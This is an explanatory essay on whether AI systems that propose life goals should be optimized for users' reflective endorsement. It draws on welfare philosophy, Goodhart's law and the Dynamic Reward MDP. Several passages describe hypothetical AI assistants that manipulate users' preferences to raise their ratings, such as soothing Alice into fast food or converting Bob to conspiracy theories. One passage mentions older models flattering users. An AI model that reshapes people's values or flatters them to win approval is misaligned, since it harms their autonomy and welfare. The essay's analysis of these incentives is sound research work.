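# Reflective endorsement as an optimization target for AI systems that propose life goals

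## What it means to judge a goal-proposing AI by its users' endorsement

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of a goal or way of living after thinking it over, as opposed to a passing liking or a click. For example, someone reflectively endorses learning the cello if she looks back on two years of it, weighs what she gave up for it, and concludes that she would do it again. People commonly treat such judgements as good evidence of what benefits a person, because she usually knows her own life better than outsiders do.

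The idea is now useful in practice because some AI systems suggest what people might do with their lives. A life-design system is an AI system that proposes goals, projects or challenges to a person and helps the person pursue them. Developers need a way to tell whether the proposals are good, and the obvious way is to ask users. This becomes a problem when developers also train the system, or choose between versions of it, by how much endorsement it yields. The system might then propose better goals, but it might also change its users until they approve of whatever it proposed. Engineered endorsement is endorsement that exists because developers optimized a system to produce it, whatever the merit of the goal.

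### What life-design systems already do

*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh et al., 2026) describes Tempo, a Stanford University prototype that tries to infer a person's long-term goals from everyday computer use. Tempo is based on the psychologist Robert Emmons's notion of a personal striving, an ongoing pursuit that someone returns to across different parts of life. The software takes screenshots, and a language model sorts what they show into a four-level hierarchy. A click or a scroll is an operation. Operations with one purpose make up an action, actions with a shared motive make up an activity, and strivings are the top level. When the first author tried it, Tempo grouped an activity about homesickness with one about health-monitoring services for family members, and inferred a striving to preserve cultural identity and family ties while living abroad.

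Behaviour alone rarely shows clearly what someone wants. A person pricing homes in another city may want stability for a growing family or to leave a community where they no longer belong. Tempo therefore asks users twelve background questions at the start and later shows them the hierarchy so that they can reword, move, merge or delete entries. Every later round of inference must respect those edits.

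Fourteen people ran Tempo on their own laptops for a week, then rated the accuracy of its strivings on a scale from −3 to +3. The mean was 1.25, and 80% of the strivings got a 1 or better. The ratings weren't checked against any outside standard, so they measure how far people agreed with a description of themselves. A version with no hierarchy and no background answers did almost as well on accuracy, at 79%. The background answers made a clearer difference when participants judged whether a striving reflected their priorities: 87% of ratings were positive with them and 73% without. They also led to confident mistakes, and one participant objected, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer."

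Two other observations affect how much weight to give participants' agreement. Several participants accepted a striving without looking at the evidence for it because they found it validating. Being recorded also changed how some of them behaved. One worked harder than usual and another blocked WhatsApp, so Tempo may have observed them acting like the people they wanted to be. The sample was small and drawn from people already comfortable with AI, so we can't tell how common either reaction would be among ordinary users.

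Tempo mostly describes goals, but describing a goal can easily become proposing one. One participant said that a version of the system used descriptions they would never have chosen for themselves but ought to consider using in future. Another participant saw a striving that was wrong but didn't know the right one, and wanted a few options to choose from. Sapkota and colleagues also built a coaching prototype on top of the hierarchy. In a session with the first author before a paper deadline, the coach pointed out that research was crowding out close relationships and suggested a fifteen-minute call home before the usual late-night food order.

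Commercial assistants make suggestions to far more people. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) describes a feature, then in preview, that reviews a user's chats and feedback overnight and suggests ideas in the morning, including next steps toward a longer-term goal such as a triathlon. Users steer it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In December 2026 OpenAI extended its "dots", assistants meant to learn what matters to a user and help before being asked, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. Most of the uses listed in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* are errands, such as getting a refund on a television, but in one the assistant helps a user start a side business and then keeps looking for customers. Only some ChatGPT users have these features. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in total by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

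People also bring large questions to chatbots unprompted. For Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), researchers sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their personal lives. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of the guidance conversations and careers for 26%. The 6% includes people who already had an option in mind, such as a job they might take, so requests for a goal make up a smaller share. The researchers acknowledge that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

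### Endorsement, its signal and the good

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives the best-known account of how endorsing a desire differs from simply having it. People have first-order desires, such as for a cigarette or a promotion, and also desires about those desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Frankfurt called the wish that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act a "second-order volition", and he thought that a creature with no such wishes would not count as a person. In these terms, to endorse a goal on reflection is to want it and, having thought about it, to want that desire to guide what you do. This account describes how someone's desires fit together at a given moment but not how they came to fit together, which matters a good deal once an AI system can influence both what people want and which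 desires they want to act on.

Suppose Ana has lost her job, and a life-design system can steer her towards one of two ways to spend the coming year. She could make furniture, which she would like now, or join a competitive online puzzle league, which she would dislike now. But with enough encouragement and some well-timed early wins, she could come to love the league, and at the end of the year she would say sincerely, on reflection, that she was glad to have joined.

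Whether the system served Ana well depends on her good, meaning whether the year was in fact good for her. Her endorsement is her considered approval of the year, a state of mind that the system never observes directly. Instead, it records an approval signal as a stand-in for endorsement, such as a thumbs-up, a survey answer or a later rating.

The signal can differ from the endorsement it is meant to measure. Ana may tap the thumbs-up to dismiss a survey, or may think the year a great success and never answer. Better surveys can narrow that gap. They do less to narrow the gap between endorsement and what is good for her, because Ana may sincerely approve of a year that served her badly, perhaps because she never learned what she had given up for it. This makes the puzzle league an awkward case. Her approval is real and her rating reports it truthfully, but because the system cultivated that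 approval, it is unclear whether it is evidence of the league's merits.

Some philosophers would say that Ana can't be wrong about whether her year went well, because a good life for her simply is one she endorses. They usually add conditions, for instance that she knows the relevant facts and that nobody has manipulated her. On that view, a year she endorses may still not have gone well, because she might not endorse it if the conditions held.

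### Measures, targets and checks

Developers can use an approval signal as a measure, a target or a check. Suppose a company asks its users, six months after they took up a new goal, whether they are glad they did. The answers serve as a measure if an analyst reads them to find out how things are going. The share of glad answers becomes a target if engineers train, tune or select the system to increase it. The company could also keep the answers from the engineers and use them as a check, which is a condition that results must meet but that the system is not trained or selected to meet. For example, it might withdraw any kind of goal that too many people regret.

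A check can easily become a target. If a company builds twenty versions of its system, discards those that fail the check and ships one that passes, it has selected for passing, even if no engineer trained on the answers.

Existing systems differ in whether they use endorsement as a measure or a target. Tempo's accuracy ratings were a measure, since participants gave them once, after the week of observation had ended. Pulse's thumbs-up and thumbs-down are much closer to a target because they shape what the user sees next. Claude's answers have the same two buttons, which share the conversation with Anthropic. Anthropic used some of these conversations, in which older models had flattered the user, to test how newer models would continue them. It was not trying to collect more thumbs-up in that exercise.

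The distinction matters because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives the everyday examples of people who care about education but measure test scores, or who care about good research but count publications. People have good reasons to use such proxies, mainly that what they care about is often too complicated to measure. Neth asks when maximizing a proxy does harm.

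A small example, set in a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020), shows how maximizing an incomplete proxy can reduce true value. A state of the world has two features, $x$ and $y$, and its true value is $x + y$. Resources are finite, so only states with $2^x + 2^y \le 20$ are possible, and neither feature can fall below zero. The best state is $x = y \approx 3.32$, with a value of about 6.64. Maximizing a proxy that measures only $x$ moves all the resources to $x$ and ends at $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, with a true value of about 4.25. This is a loss if the world began at (3, 3), with a value of 6, but a slight gain if it began at (2, 2), with a value of 4.

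So whether optimizing an incomplete measure makes things worse depends on how good they were beforehand and how far the neglected feature can fall. Suppose a user's ratings reflect their enjoyment, $x$, but not their friendships, $y$. A system that maximizes ratings could then improve the user's life if the year had been going badly, but make it worse if the year had been going well.

Neglect of whatever the measure leaves out is only one way for a target to fail. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), distinguished four forms of the law:

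- *Regressional.* Measures contain noise, and whoever picks the top scorer also picks good luck. Of fifty goals that a user rates, the winner probably owes something to the sunny afternoon on which she rated it.
- *Extremal.* A relation that holds in the ordinary range can break down at the extremes. People who enjoy a hobby more usually gain more from it, but the pursuit with the highest enjoyment ratings of all may be a compulsion.
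- *Causal.* The measure and the good may go together although the measure does not produce the good. People with worthwhile goals often talk about them warmly, and a weekly prompt to write down what you love about your goal will produce warm talk without improving the goal.
- *Adversarial.* Another party with aims of its own may learn how the measure works and exploit it. The operator of the puzzle league, knowing that the system promotes whatever users endorse, might coach its members to leave glowing reviews.

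A system that gets Ana to love the puzzle league fits the causal form best, since it raises her endorsement in a way that need not depend on the league's merits. The case could equally be called adversarial if we regard the system as an agent with its own objective. Either way, it differs from the test scores and the publication counts because the system changes the person whose verdict is the measure. That change by itself doesn't show that the league is a bad goal, since many people disliked opera or long-distance running at first and were right to persist.

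### Four views of what to do with endorsement

One view is that developers should optimize for endorsement on reflection, because a person's considered judgement is a better guide to what is good for her than her clicks or someone else's opinion of how she should live. Critics argue that a system with this aim will get endorsement by changing the person's standards. They formalize this with the Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), a model of sequential decisions in which the system can change the standards by which a person evaluates it. Another proposal is to improve the conditions under which people judge goals, such as which alternatives they have seen and how long they have had to think, so that they are less likely to endorse a poor one. Others would have the system pursue a different objective and use reflective endorsement only as a check that its proposals must pass.

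## The case for aiming at endorsement on reflection

People who favour reflective endorsement argue that it would serve users better than any other available training target for a life-design system. Much of their case comes from philosophy and economics written without AI in mind. The rest comes from research on social media feeds, whose engineers have long had to choose between targeting what users do and what they say they want.

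### Authority over one's own good

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* (1992), L. W. Sumner tied welfare to endorsement by a person's own priorities: "My life is going well for me when I can endorse or affirm it." He thought the older view that welfare is pleasant experience was too narrow. If you learned that the achievements you were proudest of were a deception, you would probably be hurt and angry, which suggests that you cared how things were as well as how they seemed. Sumner also rejected the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires come true, because a desire can come true far away, or after her death, without affecting her life.

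His book *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) develops the idea into a full theory, on which welfare is "authentic happiness". By happiness he means satisfaction with one's life, which involves both judging that it meets one's own standards and finding it rewarding. This satisfaction is authentic only if it is informed and autonomous.

Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, illustrates the information condition with a businessman who is satisfied at the end of his life because he thinks his family loves him and his firm is thriving. In fact, his wife cheated on him, his children were nice to him so they could borrow the car, and his partner has been embezzling. For Sumner, a person can be well enough informed without knowing everything, as long as no further fact would change her assessment of her life.

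The autonomy condition concerns the standards she applies. Sumner had in mind people such as a beggar without hope or a housewife dominated by her husband, who may report satisfaction because indoctrination or exploitation has lowered their expectations. In his view, such people may never have had the chance to form their own values.

These conditions greatly help a defender of endorsement. If a system wins Ana's approval of the puzzle league by hiding what a year of furniture-making would have offered, her approval is uninformed. If it gradually lowers her standards until the league meets them, her approval is not autonomous. On Sumner's account, neither kind of approval amounts to welfare, so the system has missed its target however high its ratings are. But a developer cannot tell from a rating whether either condition is met, because one depends on what Ana would think if she knew more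 and the other on how she came by her standards.

A developer would also have to decide when to ask Ana. On Sumner's view, once the businessman learns the truth, he may call his old life a farce or say it was great anyway. Petersen objects that a person may make several informed assessments of the same period, and that Sumner does not make clear which one has authority. Ana might be glad she spent the year in the league when it ends, and regret it ten years later without having learned any new facts that explain the change.

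*Can I get a little less life satisfaction please* (2023) raises another worry, called whimsicality. If satisfaction determines how well a life is going, people can decide how well their lives are going for any reason and at any time. Someone could improve her life just by resolving to expect less of it. Sumner's defenders may accept this when the resolution is really hers. But then they have to rely almost entirely on the autonomy condition to distinguish her resolution from an identical one that an AI system talked her into.

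One can defer to people about their own lives without accepting any particular theory of welfare. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Sunstein, 2020) proposes a working presumption for regulators that outsiders should defer to a person's own view of what is good for her, provided that she knows enough about her options and that behavioural biases do not distort her judgment too much. Such biases include unrealistic optimism and present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the immediate. The presumption resembles the criterion that Sunstein and Richard Thaler set for nudges, that they leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Critics dispute what that phrase means.

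The main reason for the presumption is that people know how they feel, while outsiders have to guess. Sunstein adds that people may know what they like while they have it but predict badly what they will like. This is a reason to ask Ana about furniture-making after she has done it for some months rather than before she starts.

Sunstein would apply the presumption by looking at what people choose when they have the facts, when they choose actively instead of accepting a default, when optimism and present bias are not distorting their view, and when they attend to everything relevant. A developer could do much the same. For example, she could compare the goals users keep after reading a frank account of the hours and money involved with the goals they keep without one. She could also give less weight to approval of any goal the system had filled in for the user.

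Sunstein compares many interventions to a GPS device, which helps drivers reach a destination they chose. When a life-design system helps people in this way, it fits the presumption easily. Proposing the goal itself fits less easily, but the line between the two is hard to draw. Ana may want to make furniture for its own sake, for a steady income or as part of a good life. If we describe her aim as abstractly as "a good life", Sunstein notes, nearly every choice becomes a means to it, and a promise to respect people's ends hardly constrains outsiders. A developer could then defend almost any proposal as a better way to achieve what Ana already wanted.

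Sunstein's presumption is a reason to leave people's choices alone. Using it to justify a training objective requires the further premise that nothing else a developer could aim at would do better.

### How the alternatives compare

Behaviour is the easiest thing to optimize, because software records every click and minute of attention. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared behaviour with what users say they want. They recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023, when Twitter ranked tweets by predicting engagement such as a reply, a retweet or two minutes of lingering. For each user they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The recent tweets were a baseline, since someone who follows angry accounts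 will see angry tweets under any ranking. Users read both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the baseline, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. (The standard deviation here measures how much the baseline tweets varied.) They also made readers feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected, although earlier experiments at Twitter had shown that it increased the time people spent there.

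In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built another timeline from the collected tweets that each user valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may also have contained more tweets that agreed with the reader's politics, so asking people what they want can introduce its own bias.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants blamed feed algorithms for putting engagement ahead of quality. Each then built a news feed for an invented person, a setup meant to discourage answers given just to look good. They prioritized accuracy and diversity but left room for posts the invented person would find entertaining or relevant. They found these feeds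 more satisfying and higher in quality than a reference feed that maximized engagement.

Kim and colleagues excluded four people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so the study can't show how common the gap is. People may also choose more wisely for an invented stranger than for themselves. And wanting more tweets like the last one is very different from a considered judgment about a year of one's life.

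A more serious limitation here is that both studies used stated preferences to sort existing posts. Nobody trained a system to make users report higher satisfaction. The results are good evidence that stated preferences measure what people value better than engagement does, but they don't show how accurate that measure would remain if a system were optimized for it.

Surveying people about their goals also poses a practical obstacle. Kim and colleagues repeat a standard complaint about surveys of individual posts: nobody can rate everything they see, rating is tiring, and the answers don't generalize well. Life goals are easier to survey in one respect, because a person takes up only a few and could reasonably answer questions about each. But that also leaves a developer with few answers per user to learn from, and those answers may take months to arrive.

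Momentary ratings, such as the thumbs-up in ChatGPT Pulse, at least record an opinion, but feelings in the moment can mislead as badly as clicks. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm made readers report feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. They had expected it to reduce those three negative emotions. An engineer who asked only whether the tweets made people happy would have concluded that the algorithm was working well.

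People also care about more than how they feel. Sunstein describes Mary, a professional tennis player who doesn't find tennis much fun but wants to see how good she can get. A system that maximized her mood from hour to hour would steer her towards something easier, and she would have reason to object.

Momentary feelings still matter, as one of Petersen's examples shows. A stranger points a gun at you, counts to ten and walks away. The gun turns out to be a toy. On Sumner's theory, your terror did not count against your welfare because it rested on a false belief. Petersen finds this hard to accept. A developer who looked only at informed judgements could likewise ignore a good deal of needless fear while someone pursues a goal.

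A designer could instead list what makes a life good, such as friendship, health and skilled work, and train the system to promote those things. Sunstein objects that what is good for one person may not be good for another. John Stuart Mill made a similar point in *On Liberty*, arguing that outsiders rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong and, even when right, may not fit a particular person. Even some philosophers who believe in objective goods, including Ronald Dworkin, hold that a good adds nothing to a person's life unless she endorses it.

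Sunstein leaves some room for objective lists of what makes a life good or bad. He thinks some lives are objectively terrible because they are painful, brutal or short, and that a preference for such a life may deserve no deference even if no bias explains it. A defender of endorsement can accommodate this by forbidding a few kinds of goal and letting users' considered judgement decide among the rest.

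### Help that changes what people value

Critics worry that a system with this aim will influence what people endorse. Defenders answer that people often seek help because they want such influence. A good literature teacher gives a fifteen-year-old more of the books he already likes, but she also gets him to care about books that would have bored him a year earlier. If he thanks her at thirty, most of us would take that as some evidence that she did well.

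Mill, whom Sumner quotes, offers one reason to give weight to a pupil's thanks even though the teacher helped to produce them. He says that two pleasures should be ranked by people familiar with both. The grown pupil has read both kinds of book, so he can compare them. Ana has spent a year in the puzzle league but never a year making furniture, so her gratitude is weaker evidence than his, even if it is just as sincere.

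Martha Nussbaum describes a case with higher stakes in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2000). In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, she met women who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They had known no other way of living, and at one time they had not considered themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. A government consciousness-raising programme changed their minds. They grew more discontented and began to press the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They were happy with the improvements and would not have chosen to go back.

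The case favours considered judgement over current satisfaction. The programme made the women more discontented, so a system that maximized their contentment from month to month would have had reason to avoid it, while one that aimed at their judgement after living both ways would have had reason to run it.

Facts alone often can't achieve this kind of change, as Jennifer Hawkins argues in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* (2008). One of her examples is Celie, the main character of Alice Walker's novel *The Color Purple*, whose husband beats her and tells her she is stupid. Celie presumably knows that some women leave such men. Hawkins suspects that she could learn every relevant fact, including how well she would manage on her own, and still not value the option of leaving. She changes by getting to know two women who refuse to put up with abuse. If Hawkins is right, a rule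 that let life-design systems inform people but never affect their values would forbid some of the most useful help anyone can give.

Gratitude doesn't prove that the help was good, because a pupil may also thank someone who indoctrinated him. Nussbaum instead bases her case on an independent account of what people need to be able to do and be, and gives their own desires a limited supporting role.

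### Approving of whatever is left

The women of Andhra Pradesh before the programme also illustrate the standing objection to judging lives by endorsement, which is that people come to approve of whatever they are left with. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983; reissued 2016), called this adaptive preference formation and explained it with the fable of a fox who decides that some grapes are sour only because he is sure he can't have them. Anyone who measured the fox's welfare by his preferences would see no loss in keeping the grapes from him. Elster therefore asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just arrangement when the arrangement may already have shaped those wants.

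Nussbaum gives further examples from India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion, but she did not protest. Vasanti stayed in an abusive marriage for years because she thought abuse was part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum argues that habit, fear, low expectations and unjust conditions deform what people want for themselves. Sunstein agrees that preferences which adapt to injustice or acute deprivation do not deserve authority.

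This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a life-design system offers a man only modest goals because his history contains no others. He may well come to approve of them, and anyone surveying him would count the result as a success.

Part of the objection depends on counting resignation as approval. Jayamma seems to have thought there was no point in getting upset about what she couldn't change, which is different from thinking her wages were fair. Nussbaum herself wonders whether to call Vasanti's willingness to put up with abuse a preference at all. A survey could partly separate resignation from approval by asking people whether they would choose the same life if other lives were open to them.

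Some people sincerely prefer what they have. In *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011) and earlier work, Donald Bruckner accepts that preferences adapt to what is available but denies that this discredits them. For example, a pianist who injures her hand might come to love teaching. She might never have done so if she could still perform, yet few people would call her new preference a mistake. On Bruckner's view, it is worth acting on if she endorses it on reflection. He concedes that not every kind of reflection is enough, and that requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding.

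A harder case arises when people don't know what shaped their preferences. The philosopher Ben Colburn argued that such covert influence makes a preference defective. Bruckner replied that Colburn had not shown this, and he distinguished the causes of a preference from the reasons that justify it. A woman may discover the real cause of her taste for ice cream and keep the taste anyway. But Bruckner did tighten his own test in response, requiring the person to reflect on how she came to have the preference as well as on what she prefers.

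For Ana's preference to pass Bruckner's test, she would have to learn that the system picked the league for her and timed her early wins. If she then said she had stayed for the friends and the difficulty, and would join again, her preference would have authority despite its origin.

Reflection of this kind can change people's minds. Hawkins takes an example from the film *Water*, set in India in the 1930s, in which widows live in poverty and isolation under rules they believe are religious. A young man tells one of them, Shakuntala, that families invented the rules to save the expense of feeding widows. The remark shocks her, and by the end of the film she is helping a seven-year-old widow escape.

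But the same influence may have shaped both a person's preference and the standards she uses to review it. Hawkins imagines a girl whose loving parents forbid her to speak to neighbours with different views and send her to a school that teaches female subservience and punishes independent thinking. If the girl thought about her education while it was happening, she might find nothing to resist, because she trusts the people in charge of it. Hawkins uses this example against John Christman's test of whether a person would have resisted acquiring a value if she had attended to the process. Sumner thought Christman's approach was the most promising way to spell out the autonomy condition in his own account of welfare, so the problem extends to that account.

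Bruckner's reply therefore assumes that whatever shaped the preference did not also shape the reflection. This is plausible for the pianist, since the injury ended her concerts but did not affect her judgement. It is much less plausible for someone who reviews her year in conversation with the system that proposed her goal, using a summary that the system wrote.

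## The case that a system aiming at endorsement will manufacture it

Common training objectives do not distinguish between meeting a person's standards and changing them, and may well favour changing them, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

They begin with a woman called Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers had trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health did this better than encouraging good habits. When she later asks for fast food, it soothes her and goes along with the request. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses the assistant's influence, so a survey at that point would record a success, even though her earlier self would have been horrified.

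### A model in which the judge can change

Researchers usually model a system that makes a series of decisions as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. Developers look for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total score. The reward function never changes, which is an odd assumption when the scores represent a person's preferences, because those can change.

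Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. Their Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states of the outside world and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. The new element is $\theta$, the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states she could reach. $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the score she would give a step if she were in cognitive state $\theta$. $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ is the probability of each combination of next world state and next cognitive state. This probability depends on the system's action $a_t$, so what the system does now can affect the cognitive state in which she later judges it.

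The definition of $\theta$ is broad because methods that learn from people's ratings cannot reliably separate considered values from hunger, bias or a false belief. Ana might start rating the puzzle league more highly because her values have changed or because she had a good week.

A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. The best policy then depends on which state's standards are used, and someone has to make that moral choice because the DR-MDP can't settle it.

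To say that a system influenced someone, we also need to know how she would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues imagine an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the system never does anything. The course her cognitive states would take under that policy is the inaction baseline. A policy $\pi$ influences her if it makes some other course more or less likely:

$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

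$H$ is the horizon, the number of steps over which the developers add up the score. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if and only if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person's development.

The baseline is hard to determine in practice. Without a life-design system, Ana would have talked to friends or another chatbot, and those conversations would have changed her too. Kanwal and Tran (2026) suggest in *Constructive Alignment* that the right comparison depends on the setting, and that for an educational system it might be a human tutor.

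### Which self does the scoring

With this model, a developer can write down exactly what it means to maximize someone's approval, but has to specify whose approval it is at each step. Write $r_t(\theta)$ for the score that someone in cognitive state $\theta$ would give to step $t$. Under the *real-time objective*, the person scores each step as she is at that moment:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = r_0(\theta_0) + r_1(\theta_1) + \dots + r_{H-1}(\theta_{H-1})$$

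A recommender system that learns to maximize clicks over time does roughly this, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. A life-design system that learned to maximize the sum of monthly ratings would too.

Under the *final objective*, the person's last self scores every step, including those that came before she had changed:

$$U_{\text{final}} = r_0(\theta_H) + r_1(\theta_H) + \dots + r_{H-1}(\theta_H)$$

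The final objective is the closer match to reflective endorsement, since it corresponds to asking someone at the end whether she is glad of the whole thing. The motivation is sensible, because people's judgement tends to improve with experience. Kanwal and Tran similarly define reflective endorsement by a person's last preferences, but they use it as a constraint and limit the system's influence separately. Carroll and colleagues compare the final objective to the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. They acknowledge that the comparison rests on strong simplifying assumptions.

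In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Initially, Bob scores a step with conspiracy theories at −100 and a step without them at 10. But one exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores a step with them at +100 and a step without them at −100. If the system stops showing them, he goes back to normal.

On the real-time objective, three steps of conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while three steps of doing nothing score 30. Over two steps, doing nothing scores higher, 20 to 0. For any horizon of three steps or more, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way. On the final objective, one step is enough, because the converted Bob gives 100 to the step that converted him, while the original Bob would give 10 for being left alone.

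Carroll and colleagues then prove a more general result about the real-time objective. Their Theorem 1 covers finite cases in which the person has two possible cognitive states, the natural one she starts in, $\theta_{\text{nat}}$, and an influenced one, $\theta_{\text{inf}}$. Nothing happens by chance, the system can bring about the change by taking a particular action in a state it can reach, and the change is permanent. Let $\bar{r}(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the average real-time score per step in the very long run, starting from world state $s$ and cognitive state $\theta$. Let $s'$ be the state just after the influence and $\Pi_{\text{nat}}$ the set of policies that never influence her. If there is a policy $\pi$ such that, for some $\varepsilon > 0$,

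$$\bar{r}(\pi, s', \theta_{\text{inf}}) - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{\text{nat}}} \bar{r}(\pi', s_0, \theta_{\text{nat}}) > \varepsilon,$$

then the real-time objective creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

The theorem shows that if a system could get higher average scores from the changed person than it could ever get from the person as she is, then with enough time its best policy is to change her. This is because changing her loses a fixed amount of score, while the extra approval keeps accumulating. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, since he can change back, but the same reasoning explains it. The theorem applies whether or not the change is good for the person.

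### Ana's year

Ana's choice between furniture and the puzzle league shows how this could happen with a life goal. Suppose it takes two months in the league, with plenty of encouragement and some early wins, to change her, and that she would give the following ratings per month.

| | Furniture | League | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana now | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Ana after two months of shaping | +1 | +5 | 0 |

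A year of furniture doesn't change Ana's tastes and scores 12 × 3 = 36 on the real-time objective. A year in the league scores 2 × (−3) + 10 × 5 = 44, so a system that maximizes the sum of her monthly ratings would put her in the league. The league falls 12 points behind furniture in the two months it takes to shape her tastes, then gains 2 points a month and draws level at month 8.

The final objective favours the league by a wider margin. After a year of furniture, Ana still rates it +3 a month, for a total of 36. After a year of the league, she rates all twelve months +5, including the two she disliked at the time, for a total of 60.

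| Who scores the year | Furniture | League |
|---|---|---|
| Ana now scores every month | 36 | −36 |
| Ana scores each month as it happens | 36 | 44 |
| Ana at the end scores every month | 36 | 60 |

If the shaped Ana looked back on a furniture year instead, she would rate it only 12. Her present and future selves disagree about which year is better, so it is unclear whose judgment should count.

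These numbers are invented, and different ones could change the result. If shaping could raise the league only to +4, its real-time total for the year would fall to 34 and furniture would score higher, though the league would overtake it after month 14. Under the final objective, the league would still score higher, by 48 to 36. If shaping could raise the league no higher than +3, neither objective would give the system a reason to change Ana. The argument therefore depends on whether the system can get her to like something more than she would now like the best goal available to her. That may be unlikely for a single puzzle league, but a system that can choose among thousands of goals and try many forms of encouragement has a much better chance of finding a goal she can be brought to like that much.

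### Is higher approval simply better?

A defender of endorsement could accept the arithmetic and deny that anything has gone wrong. If Ana gets more out of the league than she would have from furniture, perhaps 44 really is better than 36 and the system helped her.

This reply assumes that the ratings of different selves are on the same scale and can be added up. Carroll and colleagues show the consequences in a case where both selves would rather the system did nothing. The person's ordinary self rates each step 5 if she is left alone and 0 if she is influenced, while her influenced self gives 25 and 20. Over twelve steps, doing nothing earns only 60 on the real-time objective, while influencing her at every step except the last earns 225. Under the final objective, the best policy is to leave her alone for eleven steps and influence her at the twelfth, just before she gives her verdict,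 which earns 295.

Another objection is that the example understates how much Bob minds. If he really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score it far below −100, and lower still over a longer horizon. But if the original Bob may make his scores more extreme to get the outcome he wants, so may the converted Bob, and each can keep outscoring the other indefinitely.

Carroll and colleagues themselves point out a limit to the critics' argument. In their example, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, to work out, or it can leave her alone. Tired Diana rates a nudge −100, and energized Diana rates it +100. All the numbers are the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would side with Bob's original self and Diana's changed one. A rule based only on the ratings and how they change cannot produce both judgments.

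The model shows that the objective rewards a system for changing people whenever the change raises their ratings, and that it rewards good and bad changes equally. It doesn't show that a system aiming at endorsement will always harm people. The programme in Andhra Pradesh that taught women to expect clean water also changed the standards by which they judged their lives. The critics deny that we could tell from high ratings whether an AI system had done something like that or something like what happened to Bob. They also compare six other objectives and find that each either can encourage undesirable influence or is so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing.

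### Influence that nobody intended

A goal-suggesting app can have an influence incentive without planning to manipulate its users, because the definition doesn't require a plan. Carroll and colleagues give the extreme example of an objective that rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. If random behaviour changes people's preferences, every optimal policy changes them, so the objective counts as creating an influence incentive even though it doesn't refer to those preferences.

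Selection can have the same effect. If a company keeps whichever version of a coaching app has the happiest users after a year, it may end up with one that praises early successes so warmly that people grow attached to whatever goals they have taken up. This can happen even if neither the engineers nor the software aimed to make people attached.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, simulated this kind of selection with a news recommender. Whenever the recommender put a topic at the top of the page, simulated users became more interested in it. Users who liked the top article came back more often, and the others less often. In some runs, a single recommender learned to predict the next click. In others, twenty recommenders learned in parallel, and every ten steps the experimenters replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of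 the most accurate.

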